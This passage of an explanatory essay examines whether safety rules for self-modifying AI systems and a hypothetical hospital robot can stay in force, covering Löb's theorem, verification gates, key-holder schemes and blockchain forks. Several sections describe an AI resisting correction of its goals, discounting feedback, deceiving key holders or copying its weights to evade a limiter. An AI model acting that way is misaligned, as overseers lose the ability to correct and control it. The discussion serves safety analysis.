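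A machine can also stop answering. Solberg points out that a server can always refuse a request, and no proof system can force it to respond. The hospital has to decide in advance what to do when a response doesn't arrive. The robot's motor controller could brake if it doesn't receive a fresh signed command within a fraction of a second. A late audit report from a stationary robot is less urgent, and the hospital could respond by keeping the robot out of service.

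Finally, the committed rule may be a poor one. A certificate shows that the recorded data satisfy the formula, and Gabbay writes that the gap between a formula and real safety "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". Under the two-clause rule, if the robot stops in a doorway and blocks the resuscitation team, v is 0, so R and v²·S are also 0, and the hospital could produce a valid certificate for the entire delay.

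## Whether a rule can survive self-modification

Commitments and attestation compare a system with a fixed original, but some AI systems change themselves while in use. The hospital's robot might retrain its learned model every night on the day's deliveries. Some software agents also edit their own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that do this and build on the versions that score well on programming benchmarks. The rule may be part of the code that such an agent edits.

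### The argument against internal rules

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that no rule inside a fully self-modifying program is permanent. Their program reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor, which then runs in its place. The argument, their Corollary A1, has three steps:

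1. A safety rule written into the program is a region of its source. For every region, some sequence of self-modifications rewrites it, so some sequence rewrites the rule.
2. The program may contain an evaluator that rejects changes to the rule. But the evaluator is also a region of the source, so some sequence rewrites it as well, and the rule then has no protection.
3. To preserve the rule unconditionally, one therefore needs a boundary outside the program, in a place where the program can't write. This can be other software, hardware or an institution.

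Step 1 depends on a theorem that the program can reach every possible source text. The difficult case is the code that does the rewriting, because a program that overwrites the instruction it is executing will probably crash. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the program store the new code as inert data, redirect execution to it, and only then overwrite the old code. A checker that allows the robot a stopping distance of 0.6 metres could replace one that allows 1.2 metres in this way without the robot ever stopping.

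"Some sequence" is a weak claim, however. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues use an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that runs through all possible texts. They say that a stricter evaluator limits which changes the system makes but not which are reachable in principle. Yet they define a program's successor as whatever its stored evaluator and modifier produce. A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged fits that definition and can only ever reach itself. So the theorem doesn't show that a particular robot will drop its rule, or even that it could.

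A rule inside the source can persist, by the same kind of induction as for the speed limiter. Suppose the first version contains the rule and an evaluator that rejects any successor in which either is missing or altered. If version n contains both, then version n + 1 must too, and so on forever. The induction assumes that every change passes through the evaluator, that the evaluator has no bugs and that memory keeps its contents. A buffer overflow anywhere else in the program could invalidate the induction. Corollary A1 is right that a rule isn't protected just by being in the source, and that its protection depends on what the rest of the source does.

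The argument also assumes that the program can read and rewrite all of its source. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have that complete access. Most self-improving systems change their prompts, their stored memories or the code around the model. Engineers can also deny a program write access to its checker, but the mechanism that enforces this is a boundary outside the program, which supports step 3.

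Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight "presently the only" such boundary. That seems too pessimistic, since their corollary also allows a hardware boundary. If the robot's speed limiter runs on a separate processor whose memory the learned model can't write to, the proof about the limiter still holds however much the model rewrites itself.

Even this protection could fail if the learned model persuaded a technician to raise the limit, or copied its weights to another robot that has no limiter.

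### Changes that need a proof

Developers might want the system to improve its checker too, and to accept a change only if it comes with a proof. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) presented in *Gödel Machines* as a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with a problem solver, such as the software that drives the robot, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, a formula for expected future success.

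The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

u(switch to it now) > u(keep searching).

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for a proof that switching to a replacement program now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, the replacement takes over and may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher. The utility of continuing includes the value of anything better that the searcher might find later, so the machine switches only if switching is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

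A safety rule has no special protection in the machine and lasts only until the machine proves that removing it would raise u. Suppose the axioms state that nobody uses the north corridor at night and that checking for people takes a little time. The robot can then prove that deleting the check for that corridor will speed up deliveries and do no harm, so it deletes the check. If the axiom about the corridor is wrong, the rule no longer protects a patient who wanders in at night, even though the proof was valid. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any change that provably makes things no worse, so it could delete the check even if doing so saved no time.

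Zhang and colleagues prove that their program, given a proof-based evaluator, makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. They point out that the machine can rewrite the text of its own axioms. They also report that practical systems now evaluate rewrites with statistical estimates instead of proofs, as the coding agents do with benchmark scores.

### A successor that uses the same logic

The hospital could demand a proof that a change is safe instead of a proof that it is useful. Suppose version 1 of the robot acts only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe. It has designed version 2, which follows the same policy but finds proofs faster. Before it hands over control, version 1 has to prove that everything version 2 does will be safe.

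By reading the code, version 1 can establish that version 2 acts only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the actions really are safe, it also needs the following for every action a:

if T proves Safe(a), then Safe(a).

Anyone who trusts T would grant this, but T can't prove it without becoming useless. The notation □φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. If T could prove the line above for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including driving into a patient at full speed.

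The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to □L → φ, which means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because T can verify its own proofs. From L and □L together it gets φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with the previous step, this gives □L → φ.
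3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T can verify that proof, it proves □L, and from step 2 it gets φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The robot would have to reject a successor exactly as careful as itself. Fallenstein and Soares found in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) that loosening the logic carelessly causes a different failure, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to deliver an antibiotic at some point. Each version proves that a later version will deliver it and concludes that it can wait, so the patient never gets the drug.

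The obstacle arises because version 1 has to approve version 2's proofs before seeing them. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that approving one particular action is easier. One remedy it mentions is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to find proofs. The Airlock in Proof-Carrying Contracts avoids the obstacle in a similar way. It checks each of the agent's proofs individually and assumes, rather than proves, that its own logic is sound.

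A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggests that each version should create only successors with the same restrictions in the same logic. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because version 1 can compare the code to show that version 2 contains the same checker, without having to show that whatever the checker accepts is true. The rule then persists, but the reader acknowledges that the system can never improve its logic.

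Other escapes keep more freedom at some cost:

- Version 1 can use a stronger logic than version 2, with an extra axiom stating that version 2's logic is sound. Each successor then has a weaker logic than the last, so a robot that starts with ten such axioms runs out after ten changes.
- Researchers can weaken what the agent claims about its own reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces truth with a notion called assertibility, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.
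- The agent can settle for high probability. A participant in the online discussion *Seeking Collaborators* has "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious assumptions.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem rests on a misreading. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that an agent can't claim in advance that its reasoning is sound, and people use formal reasoning every day without making that claim. That fairly describes how engineers treat a proof checker, but it doesn't help version 1 decide whether to accept a successor that reasons in a different logic. Somebody outside the system would have to judge that.

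### Gates that must keep saying yes

A gate that rejects every change preserves the rule, but the robot never improves. Two papers from 2026 examine what an automatic gate can guarantee if it also has to let good changes through.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any such gate, the proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. In the robot's case, the update would brake for people if the gate rejected it and ignore them if the gate accepted it, so either decision would be wrong. The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, but the proof also shows how to build the update that defeats a given gate.

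Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, simulating every possible series of tosses and taking the majority answer would give a perfect gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the harmful update harder to find, but the update still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because a human isn't a computable procedure.

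To protect a safety rule, a gate has to reject every false improvement, but it doesn't have to accept every real one. A gate that demands a proof meets this requirement if its logic is sound, although Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. A hospital can tolerate missed improvements more easily than a robot that ignores people.

Time limits also defeat the self-referring update. If the gate tests each candidate for a fixed number of steps, a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself can't finish in time. But the gate then measures performance within the time limit, which may not be what people care about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

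| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update in this series loses two slow solutions and gains one fast one. None of the updates is an attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

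### A budget for mistakes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers gates that are allowed to make mistakes. For the nth proposed change, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens asks for

Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

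The total risk stays finite, so there is a chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and the system never stops improving.

Suppose the gate is a classifier that gives each change a score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap. To accept fewer unsafe changes, it has to raise its cutoff, and it then accepts fewer safe ones too. Scrivens shows that

TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on β and on how much the scores overlap.

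Under the schedule δₙ = 0.1/n², the hospital tolerates a 10% chance of accepting the first change if it is unsafe, 2.5% for the second, 1.1% for the third, and so on. The total risk is about 0.16. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, then with β = ¾, C is about 4.5 and TPRₙ is at most about 0.8/n^1.5. These bounds sum to about 2.1 over all n, so even if every proposal from now on were safe, the gate would accept at most about two of them in total, on average.

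This happens with every schedule that falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. Some slower schedules, such as δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), also have a finite total. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier might meet both conditions with one of those, but the number of accepted changes still grows very slowly.

For example, the hospital could spread a total risk of 1 evenly over 10,000 nightly updates, or about 27 years. The gate is then allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting an unsafe update, which puts the cutoff 3.72 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe scores and 2.72 above the centre of the safe ones. Only 0.327% of safe updates score that high, so the gate would accept about 33 updates in 27 years even if all 10,000 were safe. With a million updates and the same total risk, it would accept about 87. In three physical systems, Scrivens found the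 centres less than 0.1 standard deviations apart. At a separation of 0.091, the same formula gives fewer than two accepted updates out of 10,000.

A gate based on proof can escape this limit. Scrivens starts with weights verified on a list of test routes, on which the robot always stays at least m from any obstacle. Suppose m is 0.3 metres, and a proof shows that changing the weights by a distance of 1 shifts the robot's path by at most 0.6 metres. The gate can then accept any weights less than 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 away from the verified ones. Every path shifts by less than 0.3 metres, so δₙ is 0 for every change. If the proposals keep the same distribution around the verified weights, the gate accepts the same share of them each time, and ΣTPRₙ is infinite.

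This doesn't contradict the limit on classifiers, because that region contains no unsafe changes for the safe ones to overlap with. A classifier that measured distance to the verified weights could apply the same cutoff, so the advantage comes from having proved that a region is safe.

The condition ΣTPRₙ = ∞ is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts accepted changes, not progress. The robot could accept changes forever without its weights ever moving more than 0.5 from where they started. Moving them farther would require verifying a new starting point.

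The proof also covers only the listed routes, and the bound on how far the behaviour can shift is hard to calculate for large networks. Scrivens tried the method on the language model GPT-2, using a bound that was only estimated from samples. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe, but "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had not doubled.

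### When the word stays and its meaning shifts

A gate can preserve every character of a rule while the rule comes to protect fewer people. The robot's rule, written out in full, might say that for every object x,

Person(x) ⟹ d(x) > vt + v²/2b,

where d(x) is the distance to the object. A learned detector decides whether Person(x) is true, and its answer depends on its weights. Retraining changes the weights, and so changes which objects the rule applies to, without touching the formula.

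Suppose the robot earns a higher score for faster deliveries but keeps braking for trolleys piled with laundry. A nightly update makes its detector less sensitive to shapes under sheets. Deliveries speed up, and in tests with standing staff the robot behaves as before. Later, the detector fails to report a patient lying under a sheet on a low mattress. The rule file still matches its hash, the attestation report is valid, and the command to drive on complies with the formula. The rule has persisted and the robot has obeyed it, but fidelity has failed because the recorded state no longer describes the corridor accurately.

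Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe how this could happen in general. A system that modifies itself to raise a narrow score may discard internal features it needs to represent concepts such as harm or consent, if those features don't affect the score. Its behaviour in familiar tests may hardly change. Corrections may also lose their effect. If a nurse labels the patient under the sheet as a person, the learned model may store that picture as an isolated exception and still fail to recognise the next patient as a person. They illustrate the mechanism with a small synthetic study and don't claim to have validated it in deployed systems, so nobody knows how common it is.

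Requiring a proof that each change is an improvement would not prevent this kind of damage. In an earlier paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studied an agent that, like a Gödel machine, changes itself only when it can prove an immediate gain in utility. In one example, the agent uses a polynomial to separate two classes of data and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. Each step can look like progress, but if the degree grows without limit, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of examples, including the noise, and learns nothing reliable about new ones.

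One proposal is to accept a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the complexity below a cap. This preserves the agent's ability to learn from examples. For the robot, it would still matter whether those examples included patients under sheets.

The hospital could also exclude the detector from self-modification and publish a hash of its weights. The same image would then always get the same label, but the detector might not recognise a person in a protective suit introduced next year. Alternatively, the hospital could replace "person" in the rule with "any obstacle", which a laser scanner can measure without a learned concept. The rule's meaning would be much more stable, but the robot would again brake for objects such as laundry.

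A larger redesign may leave the word with nothing to refer to. For example, a new version of the learned model might predict only which parts of the corridor will be occupied, without dividing the scene into objects that Person(x) could apply to. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists problems of this kind, called ontological crises, among the difficulties for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Someone has to decide how to translate the old rule into the new model's terms, and comparing hashes can't show whether the translation is right.

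### An agent's interest in its own goals

Omohundro, who later co-wrote *Provably Safe Systems*, argued in 2008 that a capable agent would protect its goals without any gate. He reasoned that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it, so it has a reason to reject changes that would weaken that goal.

Suppose the robot gains 1 point for each delivery and loses 1,000 for each person it strikes. Without the distance rule, it would make ten more deliveries a day but strike someone every ten days on average. It would gain 10 points a day and lose an expected 100. The robot keeps the rule because deleting it is a bad idea by the robot's own values, so no one has to stop it.

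This depends on the robot judging the change by the values it has now. If it judged by the values it would have afterwards, it could approve a switch to a utility function that awards a million points for standing still. The argument also assumes an agent that consistently pursues a utility function, which a trained neural network may not do.

Even for an agent that does, the argument protects only the goal the agent actually has. Suppose training has left the robot with a penalty of 50 points instead of 1,000. Deleting the rule would then gain 10 points a day and lose 5, so the robot has a reason to delete it. An agent that wants to keep its goal may also be unable to. The robot with the correct penalty might still accept the update that misses patients under sheets if none of the scenes it uses to predict the update's effects includes such a patient.

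An agent's interest in preserving its goals can also lead it to resist people who want to correct them. If the hospital notices the mistake and tries to raise the penalty from 50 to 1,000, the robot would lose its net gain of 5 points a day, so by its current values it should resist. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an agent may do this without becoming openly hostile, by learning that certain kinds of feedback lower its score and modifying itself so that this feedback has less effect.

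## Changes made by people, and whether a rule should be unchangeable

Even if a robot can't alter its own rule, its owner, manufacturer or repair technician may be able to. Suppose the hospital keeps the distance rule on a separate processor that the learned model can't write to, and this processor installs only rule files with valid signatures. Whoever holds the signing key can change the rule in seconds, and the gate will then enforce the new rule as reliably as the old one.

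### The holder of the signing key

The hospital can divide this power among several people. It could give separate keys to its safety officer, the robot's maker and a regulator, and set the processor to require signatures from any two. Someone who steals one key then can't change the rule with it alone, and if one key is lost, the other two holders can still make changes. In general, if a change needs m of n signatures, an attacker has to win over m holders, and n − m + 1 holders can block every change by refusing to sign.

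A single key can also be split among three holders. If the key is a number s, the person splitting it chooses a random number a and gives the holders the values of s + ax for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainders after division by a prime. With s = 7, a = 3 and the prime 11, the shares are 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine the line s + ax and therefore s, while one share is compatible with every possible s. The weakness is that somebody normally has to combine the shares to sign, and that person's computer then holds the whole key.

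Neither arrangement helps if the holders sign something they don't understand. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, even though a council of key holders controlled its settings. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, the thieves posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over a million dollars of their own to build trust. They then obtained genuine pre-signed approvals from the council, which worked like a blank cheque. With these they made the platform accept a worthless token as collateral, removed the withdrawal limits and drained about half of its funds in twelve minutes.

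Drift's system applied the changes immediately. The robot's processor could instead wait until a signed rule had been in a public log for seven days, which would give staff a week to notice that someone had halved the stopping distance. The processor would need a reliable clock, and somebody would have to read the log.

Cryptography can require signatures from two of three keys, but it can't detect whether a holder signed freely, under threat or for a bribe. Institutions have to choose the holders, hold them to account and replace those who leave. Courts can also compel people who have the power to make a change. Travers Smith recounts that after a $320 million theft in February 2022, the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a finance application, to use a known flaw in its own code to recover stolen assets. The court could give this order only because someone was able to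 move the assets.

### Owners, copies and replacements

Whoever owns the robot can open it and modify it. Cryptography can make this inconvenient, for example if the motor controller accepts only commands signed by the gate, but the owner can replace the motor controller. Even Suzuki, who gave up the right to upgrade an agent's programs, acknowledges that the agent's operator can still halt or seize it. The hospital's lifts and medicine store could be set to reject a robot that fails attestation, which would make a modified robot less useful. Any further protection has to come from inspections and from laws that make the owner liable for a modified machine.

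If the developers release the learned model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model further, including on examples in which it ignores people in its path. A published hash will show that the retrained weights differ from the original, but it can't stop the training or delete the copies. Developers could keep the weights encrypted and run them only inside protected hardware, but then they would not really have released them. A licence can forbid certain kinds of retraining, and courts can punish someone who puts the retrained model in a robot if the authorities find out.

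Replacing the robots is simpler still. A hospital that finds its robots too cautious can sell them and buy others that never had the rule. Cryptography in the old robots has no effect on the new ones. Only purchasing standards or product safety law can require the new robots to have the rule.

### The DAO

Blockchains are the best-documented trial of unchangeable rules, because their designers gave up the power to amend some programs and thieves could profit from any mistake. On the Ethereum blockchain, programs called smart contracts can hold money and pay it out by rules that nobody can edit afterwards, an arrangement enthusiasts summed up as "code is law".

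The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. On 17 June 2016 someone began to drain it. The contract paid out ether, Ethereum's currency, before it reduced the recipient's recorded balance, so a program that requested another payment before the first had finished could collect repeatedly. Through payments that all followed the code, the thief took about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund's capital, then worth 50 to 60 million dollars.

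The code also made the thief wait several weeks before withdrawing the ether, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate a response. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor "any other single entity" could make the decision. On 20 July the network carried out a hard fork, a change to its software that older versions reject. At block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether, including the thief's and some that rescuers had taken out of the fund to protect it, into a contract that refunded the investors. This did not require the thief's key, because the developers had written the transfer into the software. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added new blocks, were mining on the new chain.

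Those who objected kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that people who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains, while the foundation put its resources into the new one. Ethereum Classic's supporters published a declaration of independence that defends the original chain as "free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The rule did survive exactly as written on their chain, but most users left it. Similarly, a hospital could leave the rule file in its robot unchanged and buy another robot.

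Some networks have gone further and erased part of their history. On 30 August 2026, an attacker drained $120.4 million from a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. The validators, who approve new blocks, discarded 10,961 blocks, or almost two hours of transactions. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, reports that this reversed about $111.2 million of the loss but also erased every unrelated payment from those two hours. Earlier that month, the operators of the Harmony blockchain had announced a rollback after somebody created trillions of forged tokens, according to Faridi (2026), in *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit*.

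Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist such reversals because coordinating thousands of independent operators is practically impossible. If so, the obstacle is social, and Ethereum's operators overcame it in 2016, when the network was much younger. Even if a smart contract's rules can't be changed, people can stop using the chain it runs on.

### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies supplied Ethereum wallets that released money only when several owners had signed. Wallets created after 20 July 2017 contained little code of their own and passed each request to a single shared program, the library, whose address nobody could change. The library had a setup function for recording a wallet's owners, but nobody had run it on the library itself. On 6 November a user named devops199 ran the function, became the library's owner and used the owner's powers to delete the library. The user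 wrote "I accidentally killed it" in a bug report titled "anyone can kill your contract".

The deletion blocked 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets, according to Parity's analysis, which Sophos quotes. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* puts the value at 162 million dollars. The owners still had their keys, but their wallets now sent every request to an address with no code. Fortune (2017) quotes researcher Patrick McCorry saying that only a hard fork could bring the library back.

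Ethereum had carried out such a fork 16 months earlier, and this repair would have been less drastic because it didn't require moving anyone's ether. Even so, the community voted down EIP-999, a proposal to restore the library, in 2018. In the debate, one opponent wrote that Ethereum "is as immutable as you design it to be", and another argued that reversing mistakes case by case lets some group pick winners and losers, which invites bribery.

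Parity's first proposals also raised a technical concern because they would have let someone place a new contract at the address of a deleted one. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals' Potential Problems* (2017) warned, "be careful when you resurrect the dead". A person who had relied on a contract being gone might find different code running at its address.

The ether is still frozen. *EIP-XXXX*, a newer draft written on behalf of the affected owners, tries to answer the charge of favouritism by proposing a general rule for libraries that an outsider has destroyed. Under its main procedure, the network would restore the original code if the owners of at least half the affected ether consented and the owners of less than 10% objected. One reader replied that developers would probably pay the draft little attention because it would set a precedent. Ethereum's developers have since disabled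 the instruction that deleted the library, so the accident can't happen again in the same way, but this doesn't help the 587 wallets.

The DAO and the Parity wallets were the same kind of program on the same blockchain. In 2016, people agreed to intervene in the DAO case and overrode a rule that was supposed to be permanent. They did not agree to intervene in the Parity case in 2018, so an accident stayed in place for years.

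### The argument against permanence

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. A formal rule about the world is probably wrong somewhere.
2. The error shows only in use.
3. Nobody can repair a permanent rule.
4. Therefore, permanence preserves the error.

Experience with smart contracts supports the claim that a rule probably contains a mistake. A week after the DAO theft, Szilágyi (2016) admitted in *DAO Wars* that writing smart contracts takes "much more effort" than Ethereum's developers had expected. Those contracts dealt only with balances and signatures, which a computer records exactly. A rule about hospital corridors also depends on brakes, floors and patients. Economists who study contracts doubt that anyone can foresee every circumstance.

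But the claim is weaker for short rules. If each clause has an independent 99% chance of being right, a rule with 100 clauses has a 37% chance of being right throughout (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a rule with three clauses has a 97% chance. The rule "Never command more than 2 metres per second in either direction" is short and concerns a number that the machine controls, so it might well contain no error, although someone could still have picked the wrong limit.

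The Parity case shows that reviewers can find some errors before they cause harm, which contradicts the claim that errors show only in use. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* recounts that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out the flaw in August 2017, three months before the freeze. The user recommended that Parity run the setup function itself, which would have closed the hole without changing the code, but the company didn't do it. Because reviewers miss some errors and owners ignore some of those they find, the safer claim is that some errors will remain until they cause harm. A hospital could therefore keep a rule amendable for its first few years of use, then decide whether to make it permanent.

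By definition, nobody can repair a permanent rule, but this matters less when the rule is too lax than when it is too strict. If a permanent gate allows the set of actions P, the hospital can put a second gate in front of it that allows only the set Q. The robot can then do only what is in both sets, P ∩ Q, which is never larger than P. So if the permanent rule requires 1.2 metres of clear space and this is too little on wet floors, a second gate can require 1.8. But if 1.2 metres is too much for the robot to get past the nurses' station, no additional gate will help. The frozen wallets are an extreme case of this problem, because they reject every request.

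The argument therefore succeeds mainly against permanent rules that may turn out too strict. Those who favour some permanence have three replies.

### Making only cheap refusals permanent

A rule that is sometimes too strict may still be worth making permanent if its false alarms are cheap. Let q be the chance per year that someone makes a harmful amendment, and H the number of people it would injure. Let f be the number of times per year that the rule wrongly refuses an action, in ways that an amendment would have fixed, and c the average number of people injured each time. Permanence then prevents more injuries than it causes if

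qH > fc.

Suppose a harmful amendment would occur once in 50 years and injure two people, an average of 0.04 injuries a year. A speed limit that is too low mostly causes late deliveries, so fc is close to 0 and the hospital could make the limit permanent. But if the rule that keeps the medicine drawer shut for doctors from other wards harmed one patient every ten years, fc would be 0.1. That is more than 0.04, so the hospital should keep the power to amend the rule.

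Nobody can measure these numbers well, and they change. If the hospital later began sending blood for emergency transfusions by robot, late deliveries could kill people, and the permanent speed limit would be a mistake. This reply works best for rules that would remain tolerable even if the hospital used its robots very differently.

### Amending slowly and with many signatures

Another approach is to allow amendments but require many signatures and a delay. This protects against a single corrupt official or a hasty decision and leaves a way to fix errors, but a dangerous rule stays in force during the delay.

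A theft in April 2026 showed both the benefit and the risk of letting people change a system's rules. On April 18, thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a finance service, and moved part of it to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a 12-member Security Council, any nine of whom can change its core contracts immediately. In a single transaction on April 21, the council added a function that let it impersonate the thieves' account, used it to move 30,766 ether (about $71 million) out of their reach, and removed the function. Arbitrum's members have to hold another vote to decide what happens to the money.

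Forum participants mostly approved of the action the council announced in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) but worried about the precedent. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council could in principle impersonate any address in the same way. Greenfield also noted that the lending service Aave, which relied on slower votes, could not adjust its risk settings in time during the same incident. Others asked the council to publish criteria for using its emergency powers.

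For the hospital, one compromise is to let stricter rules take effect immediately and make laxer ones wait a week. A solver that compares two versions of a policy can often tell whether the new one is stricter or laxer. Someone could still abuse the fast route by installing a rule that forbids all movement, so emergency changes should expire after a day or so unless the full group confirms them.

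### A permanent right to stop

The hospital could also keep a permanent right to switch the robot off, whatever else it makes unchangeable. This would limit the harm from any error in the other rules. On Cronos, the operators halted the chain after the attacker had moved only 9.19 million dollars to other networks. The attacker could have moved more if the operators had been unable to halt it.

Such a right matters more when an agent rewrites its own software. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made 1,085 changes to its own code in 161 days of public operation. A separate supervisor program handles the operator's emergency stop before the command reaches the agent, then ends all the agent's processes. The agent's written principles add that no code, prompt or argument may delay the stop. The paper reports no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown,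 but in one incident a mechanism for saving unfinished work activated before an operator's reset. The paper cites this incident as a reason to keep the power to halt the agent outside the code it can rewrite.

Stopping a robot can cause harm, as the robot in the doorway showed, and someone with a grudge could halt every robot in the hospital during an emergency. Stopping a robot also doesn't fix it, so if the error is in a rule that nobody can change, the hospital has to choose between running a faulty robot and scrapping it.

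### Whom the rule is protected from

Guaranteeing that an AI system cannot change a rule is different from guaranteeing that nobody can. Ouroboros provides the first guarantee. Its agent may rewrite most of its code and prompts but can't delete a core of five principles, and the operator can still halt the agent, replace it or restore an earlier version. This is useful when the main danger is the AI system, because people can correct the rule as they learn where it fails.

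The promise is weaker if the system can influence the people who hold the keys. Drift's thieves got the signatures they needed through patient deception, and a capable AI system might do the same. Requiring more signatures and a public delay would make this harder, since the system would have to deceive several people without anyone else noticing during the delay.

Making a rule unchangeable is useful when the key holders themselves are the danger. There is little point in bribing or threatening an official who has no power to loosen a rule, and rivals who distrust each other may accept a rule that neither can alter. In practice, "unchangeable" usually means only that a change would need a great deal of cooperation, which the DAO fork showed people can sometimes organise. The hospital has good reason to make its record of which rules were in force on which day unchangeable, since the staff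 who might want to edit it after an accident would be the ones with access to it. For the distance rule, it would do better to prevent the learned model from changing the number and let the safety officer, the maker and the regulator correct it together.

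## From a specification to the world

Suppose the hospital has decided who may change the distance rule, the gate provably enforces it, and attestation shows that the right gate is running. Whether anyone gets hurt still depends on the brakes, the floors and how people walk, which the rule file does not cover.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers turn what people want into instructions for a machine, gave this dependence a standard form in 1997. Let R be the requirement, S the specification, and W a list of facts about the world that hold whatever software the machine runs. The engineers have to show that

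W and S ⟹ R.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. Besides proving that a program meets S, somebody has to check that W is true and that R follows from W and S.

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the machine's environment. A specification is a requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about that environment. "At full speed, keep the recorded distance above 1.2 metres" is a specification, because the software can read the recorded distance and set the speed. "Strike nobody" is a requirement but not a specification, because the software has access only to numbers from sensors.

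### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway) and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. A reverser that opens in flight can destroy the aircraft, as happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's software therefore kept the reversers locked until it detected a sign that the plane was on the ground.

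Slightly simplified, the argument behind this design was:

- R: The reversers are available if and only if the plane is on the runway.
- S: The software releases the reversers if and only if each main landing-gear leg carries at least 6.3 tonnes.
- W: Each leg carries at least 6.3 tonnes if and only if the plane is on the runway.

R follows from W and S. If the plane is on the runway, then by W both legs carry the load, so by S the software releases the reversers. If the plane is in the air, the legs don't carry the load and the reversers stay locked.

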